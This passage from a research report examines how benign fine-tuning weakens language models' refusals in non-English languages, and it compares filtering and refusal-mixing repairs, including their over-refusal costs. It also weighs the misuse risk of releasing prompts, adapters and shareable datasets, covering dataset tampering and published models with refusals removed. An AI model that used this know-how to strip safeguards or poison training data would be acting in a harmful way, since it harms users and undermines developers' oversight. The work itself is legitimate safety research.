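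Some individual results were much less favourable. After training on Aya rows, Llama-3.1-8B gave 937 harmful answers on XSafety with MMSAFE and 121 with Bi-Anchoring. Llama-3-8B, also trained on Aya rows, gave 471 harmful answers on MultiJail with MMSAFE and 240 with SEAL. Li, Song and colleagues give no intervals, so it is unclear how much these counts would change if the training were repeated.

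The average also hides a large difference between the pools. Harmful answers fell by about 39% with Aya rows, which are closer to what most teams use, and by 82% with Nemotron rows. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) made the Nemotron dataset by adapting and translating an English collection for training guard models. Nemotron's safe rows may include refusals of harmful requests, and a filter that prefers rows similar to safe answers may select those refusals. Some of MMSAFE's reference pairs also came from a separate part of the same dataset. Part of the 82% reduction may therefore come from adding refusals, which could also make a model refuse harmless requests. Li, Song and colleagues did not test for this.

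They checked the guard on 4,800 answers, using GPT-4, translation into English, and people who read the translations. All of these gave similar totals and ranked the four models in the same order. But the check did not compare the filtering methods. The sample also looks unusual, because the guard flagged 44% of its Qwen3-8B answers, compared with at most about 13% on any test in the main results.

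### How much data a filter has to remove

The MMSAFE results compare models fine-tuned on filtered data with models fine-tuned on randomly selected data, but the paper does not report how safe the models were before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on filtered data could give 60% fewer harmful answers than one fine-tuned on random data and still be less safe than the original model.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report this comparison for English data and a milder filter, which removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 rows. The table shows the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were harmful on DirectHarm4, a test of direct harmful requests.

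| Training data | Before tuning | All 10,000 rows | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |

Removing a fifth of Alpaca almost restored the original rate, but removing a fifth of Dolly left the model far less safe than before. The damage in Dolly must be spread over many more rows. Multilingual-Benign-Tune is modelled on Dolly, so a mild filter might not be enough there either.

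MMSAFE kept only 20% of its 200,000 rows, which would be harder to do with a pool as small as the Purdue team's 1,800. Models trained on the selected rows scored about as well in maths and coding as before fine-tuning, and often better on multilingual tests. But Li, Song and colleagues did not compare them with models trained on the whole pool, so it is unknown whether discarding the other rows lowered these scores.

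### Adding refusals to the training data

The alternative is to keep all the rows and add examples of refusals. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made LLaMA much safer. With too many of these examples, models also refused safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

Mixing in refusals adds the term for them that ordinary fine-tuning lacks:

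L = L_user + ρ L_align,

where L_user measures the error on the team's own rows, L_align measures it on the refusals, and ρ sets their relative weight. In practice a developer can simply add the refusals to the dataset and repeat them to give them more weight.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, proposed a more elaborate method. At each training step, it computes two gradients, which show how the weights would have to change to reduce each error. If the dot product of g_user and g_align is negative, the two conflict, and a step that helps with the team's task makes the refusals worse. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

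g′ = g_user − [(g_user · g_align) / |g_align|²] g_align.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_user = (3, −1) and g_align = (0, 2). Their dot product is −2, so they conflict, and the formula gives g′ = (3, 0). With ρ = 1, the update uses g′ + g_align = (3, 2). The model still learns the task through the first weight, but the task no longer pushes the second weight against the alignment gradient.

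SafeGrad also uses a different L_align, which compares the probabilities that the tuned and original models assign to every possible next token after a harmful request. This trains the tuned model to match the original's full behaviour instead of the wording of one refusal.

Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for datasets poisoned with harmful rows. As the share of these rows rose from 5% to 25%, harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 37.5% with simple mixing, but only from 3.3% to 4.2% with SafeGrad. On entirely harmless data, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02, which means they barely conflicted on average. Individual steps may still conflict, but there is less reason to expect SafeGrad to beat simple mixing on such data.

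### The two repairs compared on harmless data

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested both methods on Tiny Aya Global. They collected 47 of the model's own refusals to MultiJail prompts (18 in English, 13 in Korean and 16 in Chinese) and kept those prompts out of the evaluation. One version of the training data contained each refusal once and another contained it five times. SafeGrad used the same 47 refusals, about as many times in total as training on the version with five copies did.

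The table gives averages over the two seeds used for this comparison. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Korean flagged rate | English over-refusal | Korean over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| Harmless rows only | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Refusals mixed in once | 8.4% | 14.8% | 9.4% |
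| Refusals mixed in five times | 6.2% | 15.0% | 10.6% |

Five copies nearly removed the Korean increase, but the model then refused about 37 of the 250 harmless English prompts, up from 24. SafeGrad removed less of the increase and left over-refusal close to its original level. A single copy raised over-refusal almost as much as five did and had no detectable advantage over SafeGrad in Korean.

SafeGrad's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is a confirmatory result, while the advantage of five copies over SafeGrad is exploratory, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 5.2 points. Each method ran in only one configuration, so a different number of refusals or value of ρ might give a better balance.

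SafeGrad raised the model's refusal rate on harmful Swahili prompts to 4.6 points above its original level, even though none of the 47 refusals was in Swahili. Training on harmless rows alone had lowered the rate. A developer may thus be able to restore refusals in a language for which it has no refusal examples, though the guard is unreliable in Swahili.

The repair results call for caution for two main reasons. First, the refusals came from MultiJail, the benchmark also used for testing, so the model may have learned to recognise that style of prompt. Second, nobody read the repaired models' answers. The guard already overstated the damage from fine-tuning, and it may also overstate the repair if it responds to explicit refusal phrases, which the models learn directly from the refusals mixed into their training data.

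A second benchmark partly addresses the first concern. On 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, fine-tuning on harmless rows raised the Korean flagged rate by 10.5 points. SafeGrad lowered that rate by 7.2 points, and five copies lowered it by 8.5. The repairs therefore work beyond MultiJail, at least as judged by the same guard on unchecked machine translations.

How much over-refusal increases depends on the model and the task. When the team trained Tiny Aya to summarise news, five copies again lowered the Korean rate without hurting the summaries, but English over-refusal rose 9.5 points above the original level. SafeGrad had no detectable effect on the Korean rate in that experiment. On Granite, SafeGrad raised English over-refusal from 9.6% to between 21.6% and 25.2%, so it does not always cause less over-refusal than the copies do.

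### Larger sets of refusals in more languages

A few dozen refusals may be enough for one fine-tuned model. Developers who want to strengthen refusals in many languages need more, and often have to translate them. For *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) machine-translated an English set of harmful prompts with good and bad answers, and used it to train Llama-2-7B-Chat in six languages. Their method disturbs the model's hidden states to provoke harmful answers while training it to refuse. The rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 75% in those languages, and also fell in Greek and Vietnamese, which were not in the training data. Training with English refusals alone raised the rate in English, Spanish and Mandarin.

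Translation quality again mattered. Dunca and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary conversations to preserve its general abilities. The version trained on English conversations was safer in most languages than the one trained on translated conversations, and they suspect this was because some translations were nonsensical.

Krasnodębska and colleagues designed RefusEU partly to test whether refusal training in one language is enough. They first disabled the models' existing refusals, so any later refusals had to come from the new training. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) report in *How I Aligned Your Model* that English-only training transferred unevenly.

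Neuwinger and colleagues designed MSafeTemp, a dataset with training prompts in 44 languages, to reduce over-refusal. They replaced the dangerous words in harmful English prompts with blanks, translated the resulting templates, and filled the blanks once with harmful content and once with harmless content. Because the phrasing is the same in both versions, a model that trains on them has to learn which content is dangerous.

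They trained several models on refusals of the harmful prompts and useful answers to the harmless ones. A second stage, preference training, taught each model to choose the better of its own answers. The table shows each rate before training and after each stage. The rates in the first two columns were measured on MSafeTemp's own test prompts in up to 60 languages.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | School maths score |
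|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

The first stage greatly reduced harmful answers but increased over-refusal in all three models, and the second stage reversed much of that increase. Maths scores fell by 7 to 16 points and hardly recovered. Neuwinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the ordinary instruction data in the mix.

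Over-refusal looks worse on a test that does not use MSafeTemp's templates. On OR-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B refused 4.6% of supposedly harmless prompts before training, 35.7% after the first stage and 24.8% after the second. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts are harmful, so some of these refusals are correct. But the near-complete recovery on MSafeTemp's own prompts probably makes the method look better than it is.

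The harmless labels in MSafeTemp are doubtful too. Native or fluent speakers with safety expertise agreed with 91% of the harmful labels they checked, but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often thought a softened or fictional version of a harmful request was still harmful. A model may therefore be right to refuse such a prompt, and training it to answer may make it too permissive.

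## The case for publishing the data openly

Researchers could build and compare these filters and repairs because other teams had already published multilingual data. Most safety research is in English, but a model that stays safe in English after fine-tuning may become less safe in Portuguese. Developers therefore need to test in every language they serve, but small teams cannot write a test set for each one. If the data are public, these teams can run the tests themselves, and other researchers can repeat the experiments that showed this risk.

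### How little safety research covers other languages

Yong and colleagues counted safety papers at the main language technology conferences and workshops. In 2020, six papers covered only English and one covered another language. In 2024, 118 covered only English and 35 covered another language. They call this a widening gap. From 2023 to 2024 the gap widened in absolute numbers because the whole field grew, while the share of papers covering another language was nearly unchanged, at 24% in 2023 and 23% in 2024.

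Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth of the attention that English did. Smaller languages mostly appeared in comparisons of many languages. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Danish and Irish, which Hawkins and colleagues included in their release, are missing from Yong and colleagues' chart of the languages studied.

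A later review gives a starker figure. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, classed 189 of 207 safety studies as English-only or mostly English and found only 18 that meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. Elsewhere they describe the 189 as work on English and other high-resource languages, so some may cover Chinese or French. They searched only for publications in English, which they think makes their count of low-resource work too high. It could equally be too low, since researchers who write in other languages may be more likely to study those languages.

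Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies that did look beyond English. The studies' datasets covered 111 languages, but very unevenly. About 90% included a language from the top level of the 0-to-5 scale of online data, 28% included one from level 2, the level Irish is in, and 8% included one from level 0. Tagalog appeared once. Only nine studies tested fine-tuned models, and most of the others tested models as their developers had released them. The field is already small, and little of its research examines how fine-tuning changes safety outside English.

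Mustafa and Wu found that 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks in their review focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 general ability benchmarks. They chose the ability benchmarks as examples of good methodology, so the two groups are not comparable samples. Still, the ability benchmarks show that researchers can collect data in these languages when they try.

### What a test in one language misses

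The Gemma model's compliance rose fourfold in Portuguese while generally falling in English, so an English test can miss a large change. The Purdue experiments show that testing in one more language may not be enough. Nikkumbh and colleagues ran their tuned models on two sets of harmful prompts, MultiJail and the unsafe part of XSTest. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, in the share of answers that their guard flagged.

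| Language | MultiJail | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Korean | +12.7 | +10.5 |
| Chinese | +4.4 | +11.8 |
| Swahili | +0.3 | +0.5 |

Chinese looked much less affected than Korean on MultiJail, but the team detected no difference between them on XSTest. A developer who tested only in Chinese, and only with MultiJail, would have underestimated the problem in Korean. MultiJail flags also rose by 11.7 points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese, although the training data contained none of these languages. The exact sizes of these increases are doubtful because nobody has checked the guard in those three languages.

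The kind of error can differ as well. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports results for the same XSTest prompts in English and eleven other languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. A second model refused unsafe prompts at a similar rate in most languages, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. These figures compare languages, not a model before and after fine-tuning, but they show that a model can score well in English and still refuse too few unsafe prompts or too many safe ones in other languages.

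English tests have some use. In the Purdue experiments, refusals of harmful English prompts also fell, which would have warned a developer who tracked them. But the developer could not have told from those tests which other languages had changed or by how much.

### What a small team can afford

Computing is no longer the main obstacle. Nikkumbh and colleagues did 45 training runs on one Apple laptop in 44.1 hours. A typical run on 1,800 rows took about 78 minutes. They rented cloud processors for the second model and some other experiments, and those 43 jobs would have cost $39.60 at list price. These figures leave out the laptop and the authors' time, and the team had outside mentoring and computing credits. But three people produced the study within weeks of starting on 2 November 2026.

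Checking text in many languages takes more money and more people. Hawkins and colleagues needed a native speaker of each of their eight languages to review 440 test prompts, 100 training rows and 100 back-translated answers, for a total of 5,120 items across all eight. They do not report the hours or the cost. If each item took one minute, the work would take about 85 hours. At the $19 to $54 an hour that professionals earned for adapting another multilingual test set, it would cost roughly $1,600 to $4,600, or 40 to 116 times the Purdue team's cloud bill. The true cost could be much higher or lower, since some prompts need only a glance and others a full rewrite.

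For many teams, finding people who can read the language would be harder than paying them. The Purdue authors could label Korean and Chinese answers themselves, but none of them read Swahili, so they had to label the Swahili answers from English translations. A reviewed public test set solves only part of this problem. It gives a Danish developer 440 prompts that a Danish speaker has already corrected, but the developer still needs a reliable way to judge the model's Danish answers.

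The data is needed because developers adapt models to languages that the original safety tests did not cover. Yong and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, whose report described adversarial testing in eight languages. Other developers later adapted the model to Indonesian, which was not among the eight.

A convenient test can also give false assurance, because translated prompts leave out harms that have no English counterpart. In South-East Asia, as Yong and colleagues explain, "banana" can be an insult for people of Asian descent whom the speaker accuses of abandoning their culture. The developer has still found a problem if compliance rises on translated prompts about fraud or violence, but a level result applies only to SORRY-Bench's 44 topics and not to local insults. Publishing the prompts at least lets speakers of the language see what is missing and write additions, which they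 could not do from a score alone.

### Has anyone reused the data?

By early December 2026, about six months after the release, no published study appeared to have trained a model on Multilingual-Benign-Tune or tested one with SORRY-Bench-Multilingual. Companies may have used the data privately, and six months is a short time to plan, run and publish an experiment. Still, the benefits of this release are mostly potential so far.

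The Purdue study directly follows up on the Oxford finding but uses different data. Nikkumbh and colleagues trained on Bactrian-X, with further runs on the Aya Dataset and on XL-Sum, a collection of news summaries, and tested on MultiJail and XSTest. They do not explain why they did not use the Oxford data, but one likely reason is that it includes neither Korean, their main language of interest, nor Swahili.

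The study was a better test of the general claim because it used different data. Harmless fine-tuning again affected languages unevenly, even with different rows, prompts, models and scoring, so the effect cannot be a quirk of the Oxford translations. The study cannot show whether the Oxford numbers are right. Checking them would require training on the same rows and testing with the same prompts, which the release makes possible.

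Other open datasets have a clearer record of reuse. In the Purdue study, Li and colleagues developed the MMSAFE filter with training rows from two public collections and test prompts from three more, and the work could hardly have been so cheap without them. *Multi-SFT* (2026), which presents an openly licensed multilingual training set, measured the set's effect on safety with M-ALERT, an existing machine-translated test. Open multilingual data do get reused, so the Oxford release may be too.

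Reuse can also spread mistakes. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of AI agents in 41 languages, reports that none of the six public benchmarks it drew on was usable as distributed. The faults were ordinary data preparation errors, easy to miss because the faulty files loaded and produced scores without any error message. Nikkumbh and colleagues found a similar fault in SafeTune, a software library for repairing fine-tuned models. It contained the same file of test prompts under several language codes, so users could have believed they were testing several languages when they were testing one. The team caught the fault because the files were public, and reported it to the library's developers along with other problems.

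Replication is easiest when researchers publish the models' answers too. Nikkumbh and colleagues did this for most of their experiments and wrote software that rebuilds 77 tables from the public files without running a model. A Danish speaker who doubts the Oxford results, however, would have to retrain and rerun the models before reading their answers.

### Would published results be enough?

Hawkins and colleagues could have published only their compliance rates and kept the prompts private. Developers would still have learned that a problem exists, and the rates might have helped them choose a model to start from. But each rate describes one model after training on one dataset. If a company fine-tunes Tiny Aya on its own customer-support messages, it cannot look up the resulting compliance rate, because nobody has tested that combination. The company needs either prompts to test the model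 itself or an outside organisation that holds the prompts and will run the test for it.

A model's average score across languages can hide a much lower score in one of them. Yong and colleagues recalculated results from XSafety for models released in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT had the best average harmlessness score over ten languages, 85.6, but scored only 62.6 in Bengali, its worst language. Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.2 and never fell below 70.1. A developer choosing between these two by average would have picked the one with the lower minimum score. A third model, Vicuna, averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

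Combining safety and ability scores in one average hides how datasets differ. A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 37.0 over eight multilingual tests when trained on the *Multi-SFT* data, compared with 36.5 when trained on the baseline data. The lead came entirely from the safety test, M-ALERT, where the scores were 43.6 and 29.0. On the other seven tests, the baseline was ahead by 37.6 to 36.1. Anyone who saw only the overall averages would have concluded that the datasets were about equally good, even though the *Multi-SFT* data produced a much safer model and the baseline data a slightly more able one.

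Publishing a separate score for each language and test would fix these problems without releasing any prompts. The case for releasing prompts depends on developers' need to test models that nobody else has tested. They do not need the training rows for this, because a developer checking a product has already trained it on other data. Multilingual-Benign-Tune is useful mainly to researchers who want to compare languages under matched conditions, so the case for publishing it depends more on whether they use it.

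### Who should build and control the data

Lucas and colleagues argue that the people affected by a model should decide what counts as harm in their language. In their view, adding languages to a test designed elsewhere leaves the important decisions with its designers. They also warn that collecting more data in minority and indigenous languages can be unethical if speakers have not consented or receive no share of the benefits.

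Few safety benchmarks meet this standard. Of the 27 that Mustafa and Wu scored, 2 (RTP-LX and BengaliMoralBench) involved speakers throughout the design, 17 had some review by native speakers, and 8 had no community involvement. SORRY-Bench-Multilingual would probably belong with the 17, because native speakers corrected its wording but its topics came from the English original.

Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) comes closer to what Lucas and colleagues want. It contains 655 assessments of chatbot answers to 120 expert-written prompts about migration and asylum, and compares English with Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Native speakers from Respond Crisis Translation judged the answers. Taraaz is the dataset's named steward, so users know whom to contact about errors or permissions. Such projects tend to be much narrower than machine-translated benchmarks,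 and this one covers only one field and four languages besides English.

The concern about consent applies less to the Oxford data because the project did not take stories, recordings or private messages from Irish or Tagalog speakers. The question of who defines harm still applies fully, because Irish speakers had no say in which 44 topics the test would cover, although they can download the prompts and criticise them.

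Giving communities control would not settle every disagreement, because speakers of the same language hold different views. IndoSafety treats regional separatism as a category of harm, but some Indonesians would call it a legitimate political position. Lucas and colleagues point out that at least 22 countries require automated content moderation and that governments could use such systems for censorship. A locally written list of harms could be used for censorship too, particularly if officials write it. If the list is published openly, speakers who disagree with it can at least read it and propose another.

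## How published data could be misused, and how much they add

Anyone can download open data, including people who want a model to help them do harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe how the same publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them. For multilingual safety data, the balance depends on which material a team publishes and on what a malicious user could get without it.

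### What could go wrong with each kind of material

Training rows with no harmful content can weaken a model's refusals, and a screen that checks only content will miss them. Nikkumbh and colleagues screened the Bactrian-X rows with their guard before training and removed 26 items that it flagged or that contained refusals. Tiny Aya's refusal rate on harmful prompts still fell after training on the rest, by 5.3 percentage points in English, 8.1 in Chinese and 10.3 in Korean.

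This matters most to companies that keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it through an online service. Such a company may screen the rows customers upload, but it would have no reason to reject harmless ones. Someone with an open model doesn't need harmless rows, because nobody checks what they train on. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned only open models, so their results do not show whether the rows would weaken a closed one.

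People can also cause harm with the data unintentionally. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending their analysis to people who use published research carelessly. A small team might train a Portuguese assistant on Multilingual-Benign-Tune because they assume from the name that the data is benign, then launch it without testing whether it refuses harmful requests. A clear warning beside the download would help that team but wouldn't stop a malicious user.

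*Translated test prompts* save a malicious user the work of writing and translating requests. They also let someone removing a model's refusals measure progress in each language.

*Results* show which combinations of model and language are weak. In the Oxford paper, for example, Gemma-3-4B became much more compliant in Portuguese after Portuguese tuning. But the published rates are for copies trained on one dataset, and a company's product will have different training data and perhaps different filters. For models that nobody has tuned, the rates mostly show English to be the weak language, since compliance before tuning was usually higher in English.

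*Model answers* may be harmful in themselves, and Nikkumbh and colleagues published answers in ten languages. In Korean, the guard flagged about 52 of the 291 answers from a typical tuned copy. The dataset pages warn readers about the content, but the warning doesn't prevent misuse. The answers probably add little, however. Most are no longer than 256 tokens, which leaves little room for detail. The original model is also public, and the team always chose its most probable next token, so anyone who runs it with the same settings should get nearly the same text.

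*Fine-tuned weights* are ready to use, and the Purdue adapters include ones that make Tiny Aya less safe.

### Tampering with data that others train on

Tampering with open datasets is a different risk. A malicious contributor could add rows to a shared dataset, or upload a changed copy under a similar name, and weaken the model of every team that trained on it. If the rows looked harmless, a content screen would not find them, and a team that could not read the language would be unlikely to notice anything odd.

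Reading a sample offers limited protection. If somebody changed 10 of 1,000 rows, a reviewer who read 100 at random would miss all ten with probability

C(990, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 0.35,

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k rows from n. With 50 changed rows, the chance of missing them all falls below 1%. Even then, the reviewer has to recognise a changed row on reading it, and one that looks like an ordinary question and answer may pass.

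The threat is plausible, though the evidence concerns models and platforms, not datasets. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* describes a flaw that could have let outsiders hijack models on Hugging Face, where both the Oxford and Purdue teams published their data. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents hacked the same site in 2026. Neither article reports that anyone altered a dataset.

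A team can protect itself against later changes by recording the exact version it uses, as Nikkumbh and colleagues did for their models, but this does not help if the data were bad from the start. Multilingual-Benign-Tune is currently a poor target because few people seem to train on it.

### Expected harm with and without a release

A list of possible misuses does not show how much a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the question should be about marginal risk, with existing technology or closed models as the baseline. For a dataset, this can be written as

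R = E[harm with the release] − E[harm without it],

where E stands for the expected value, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. R is negative if the release prevents more harm than it causes.

Suppose a team is deciding whether to publish test prompts in one language. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year 2,000 people try to get harmful help from a model in that language, and 30% succeed. In addition, 50 products in the language have weakened refusals that their developers have not noticed, and each product gives harmful help to 8 people a year. Without the release, this makes

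2,000 × 0.30 + 50 × 8 = 1,000 cases.

With the release, 30.5% of the would-be misusers succeed, but five developers use the prompts to find and fix the fault in their products:

2,000 × 0.305 + 45 × 8 = 970 cases.

Publication therefore prevents 30 cases a year. The table shows how this changes with the two estimates that matter.

| Rise in misusers' success rate | No products fixed | One fixed | Five fixed |
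|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | +10 cases | +2 | −30 |
| 2 points | +40 | +32 | 0 |
| 5 points | +100 | +92 | +60 |

The original success rate of 30% does not affect the result, because only the rise counts. The average harm per case does not change whether the release is beneficial or harmful on balance, as long as it is the same for both groups. If five developers fix their products, the release does more harm than good only if it raises misusers' success rate by more than 2 percentage points. The size of that rise depends on what misusers already have. If no developer uses the prompts, any rise makes the release harmful on balance, so the lack of published reuse of the Oxford data matters here too.

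### What a malicious user already has

Machine translation is free and easy to use, and the Oxford test prompts add only correction by native speakers. Researchers need that correction to measure accurately, but a malicious user only needs an answer and can reword a clumsy prompt until it works, or ask in English and translate the reply.

Other training data are just as easy to find. Bactrian-X alone has 67 times as many rows per language as Multilingual-Benign-Tune. The Purdue team also saw more flagged Korean answers after training on 519 rows of the Aya Dataset, and a rise of 4.5 points after training on news summaries. The Oxford rows are not especially effective at weakening refusals, and in the smallest Qwen model they mostly strengthened them. Someone who wants to remove refusals from an open model can use data made for that. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey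 by a security company, counted 178 such datasets on Hugging Face.

Most malicious users would not need to train anything, because other people have already published models without refusals. Several surveys have tried to count these models. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, gives the number of models altered by one popular method. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) are academic studies that define such models more broadly.

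| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original models with refusals removed, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of such models, same period | 8,164 |
| WYSU | Models altered by one method, May 2026 | Over 6,000 (about 600 in 2024) |
| Stokel-Walker | Models tagged as having no safeguards, July 2026 | Over 6,500 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Repositories of safety-modified models, 2025 | 8,608 |
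| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | "Uncensored" models, 2025 | 11,598 |

These counts overlap, so they cannot be added together, and none is exact. 10a Labs relied on a single AI classifier and did not measure its accuracy. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives the highest figure, but its definition is so broad that the most downloaded entry is an ordinary base model, which never had safety training to remove. Still, every count is in the thousands, and the number is growing. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 new originals a month until a new tool automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

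The altered models also comply with harmful requests more often than a typical model produced by harmless fine-tuning. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe prompts on average and modified ones with 74.1%, according to 10a Labs' summary of the study. The Purdue copies of Tiny Aya gave flagged answers to 17.9% of harmful Korean prompts and to a smaller share of English ones. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but someone looking for a compliant model would choose the altered models over the Purdue copies.

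Fine-tuning on harmless data can sometimes reduce a model's refusals as much as deliberate attempts to remove them. After training on the Hindi rows, Gemma-3-1B answered about three quarters of the SORRY-Bench prompts in English. But Qwen3-0.6B answered even more of them without any fine-tuning. Very small models that comply with harmful requests are easy to find, and their usefulness to a criminal depends on what information they can provide.

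This comparison has two gaps. The surveys do not report how well the altered models work in Danish or Tagalog, so the totals may overstate the alternatives available to someone who can use only one of those languages. Open models also lag behind the best closed ones in capability, though by less than a year according to the International AI Safety Report, which WYSU cites. Someone who wants the most capable model must therefore still get past a closed model's safeguards, and prompts in a less protected language might help. However, the Oxford and MultiJail prompts are direct requests with no added technique for getting round a refusal, and developers of closed models can also use them to test their safeguards.

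### Who gains most from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders. They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway (*counterfactual possession*) and how well they could absorb and apply it. For defenders, they consider the same two factors and three more: how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

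A publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the material but could not have produced it themselves. The zone differs between parts of a release. Code mainly helps people with less skill, because experts can rebuild it from the paper, while trained weights mainly help people who cannot afford the training.

Few attackers would need published translations of prompts, because someone who can run or access a model can usually use a translation website too. A developer of a Danish product may well need them, because the prompts have to be accurate and the developer may be unable to afford a native speaker to review them. This is the best reason to think that the translated prompts help defenders more than attackers.

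The adapters are harder to judge, because publishing one saves an attacker and an honest researcher the same short training run. However, the researcher may need that exact adapter to repeat a test, while the attacker can use any compliant model, including the better ones already available.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases. They contrast AI with software security, where a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Many misuses of AI instead exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, and nobody can send out a fix for those.

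Weakened refusals fall between these cases. A developer can fix them by adding refusals to the training data, much as a programmer repairs a fault. But thousands of small teams fine-tune their own models, and each has to learn of the problem and fix it. The maker of an open model could strengthen its refusals in more languages before the next release, but this would not change the copies people have already downloaded.

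### Small savings and releases that nobody can take back

The case for a low marginal risk depends on each malicious user gaining little, but small gains can add up if there are enough users. In the invented example, suppose 200,000 people were trying to misuse models instead of 2,000, and the release raised their success rate by 0.05 percentage points. The release would then cause 100 more cases a year, while fixing five products would prevent 40.

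Easy access to a ready-made adapter or a sorted list of prompts may also tempt people who would never have made their own. Alan Woodward, a security researcher whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he sees offering everyone models without safeguards as a different matter.

Mistaken releases are also hard to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that risks spread "irreversibly once weights are released". 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original model without refusals 2.4 times on average, so removing the original leaves the copies in place. The same would be true of a dataset, which is a much smaller file. A team that is unsure can still publish later, which is a reason to delay or restrict the riskier parts of a release even when the expected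 harm looks small.

The risk of misuse depends on the material published. Model weights keep working as they did at release, but results for particular models become less useful to attackers as people move to newer ones. Prompts stay useful longer because people can try them on any later model, though a prompt alone teaches a malicious user little.

### Later disputes over the baseline

If researchers judge a release by comparing it with what already exists, they may use each release to justify the next, a problem Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated. In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the largest versions of GPT-2, a text generator, and two master's students at Brown University released a replication partly to show that the delay was futile. Researchers often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that argument, as well as the argument that a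 paper adds only a little to earlier ones. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt.

Several later works develop this objection. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open model against the previous one, because nobody can withdraw either of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises unnoticed because each step looks small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours marginal risk for threats that existed before AI, but raises the problem of whose systems belong in the baseline. If competitors' models count, each company can justify its own recklessness by pointing to the others. The paper also calls for absolute numbers, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than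 a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

For multilingual data, the slope these critics describe would run from MultiJail to XSafety to SORRY-Bench-Multilingual, with each test set adding little to the ones before it. The argument for publishing prompts still holds if the baseline excludes those earlier sets, because it relies mainly on machine translation, which would exist whatever safety researchers did. The argument for publishing weakened adapters is more vulnerable to this criticism because it relies on the thousands of similar models that other people have released, and the critics reject that reasoning.

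A baseline can also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk in the making of sexual images of people without their consent, but little in the automated search for software flaws, where they knew of no successful misuse. By September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic had found that an open model could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. The judgement about software flaws may have been right in 2024, but nobody should rely on it now. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheap and available, but a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow.

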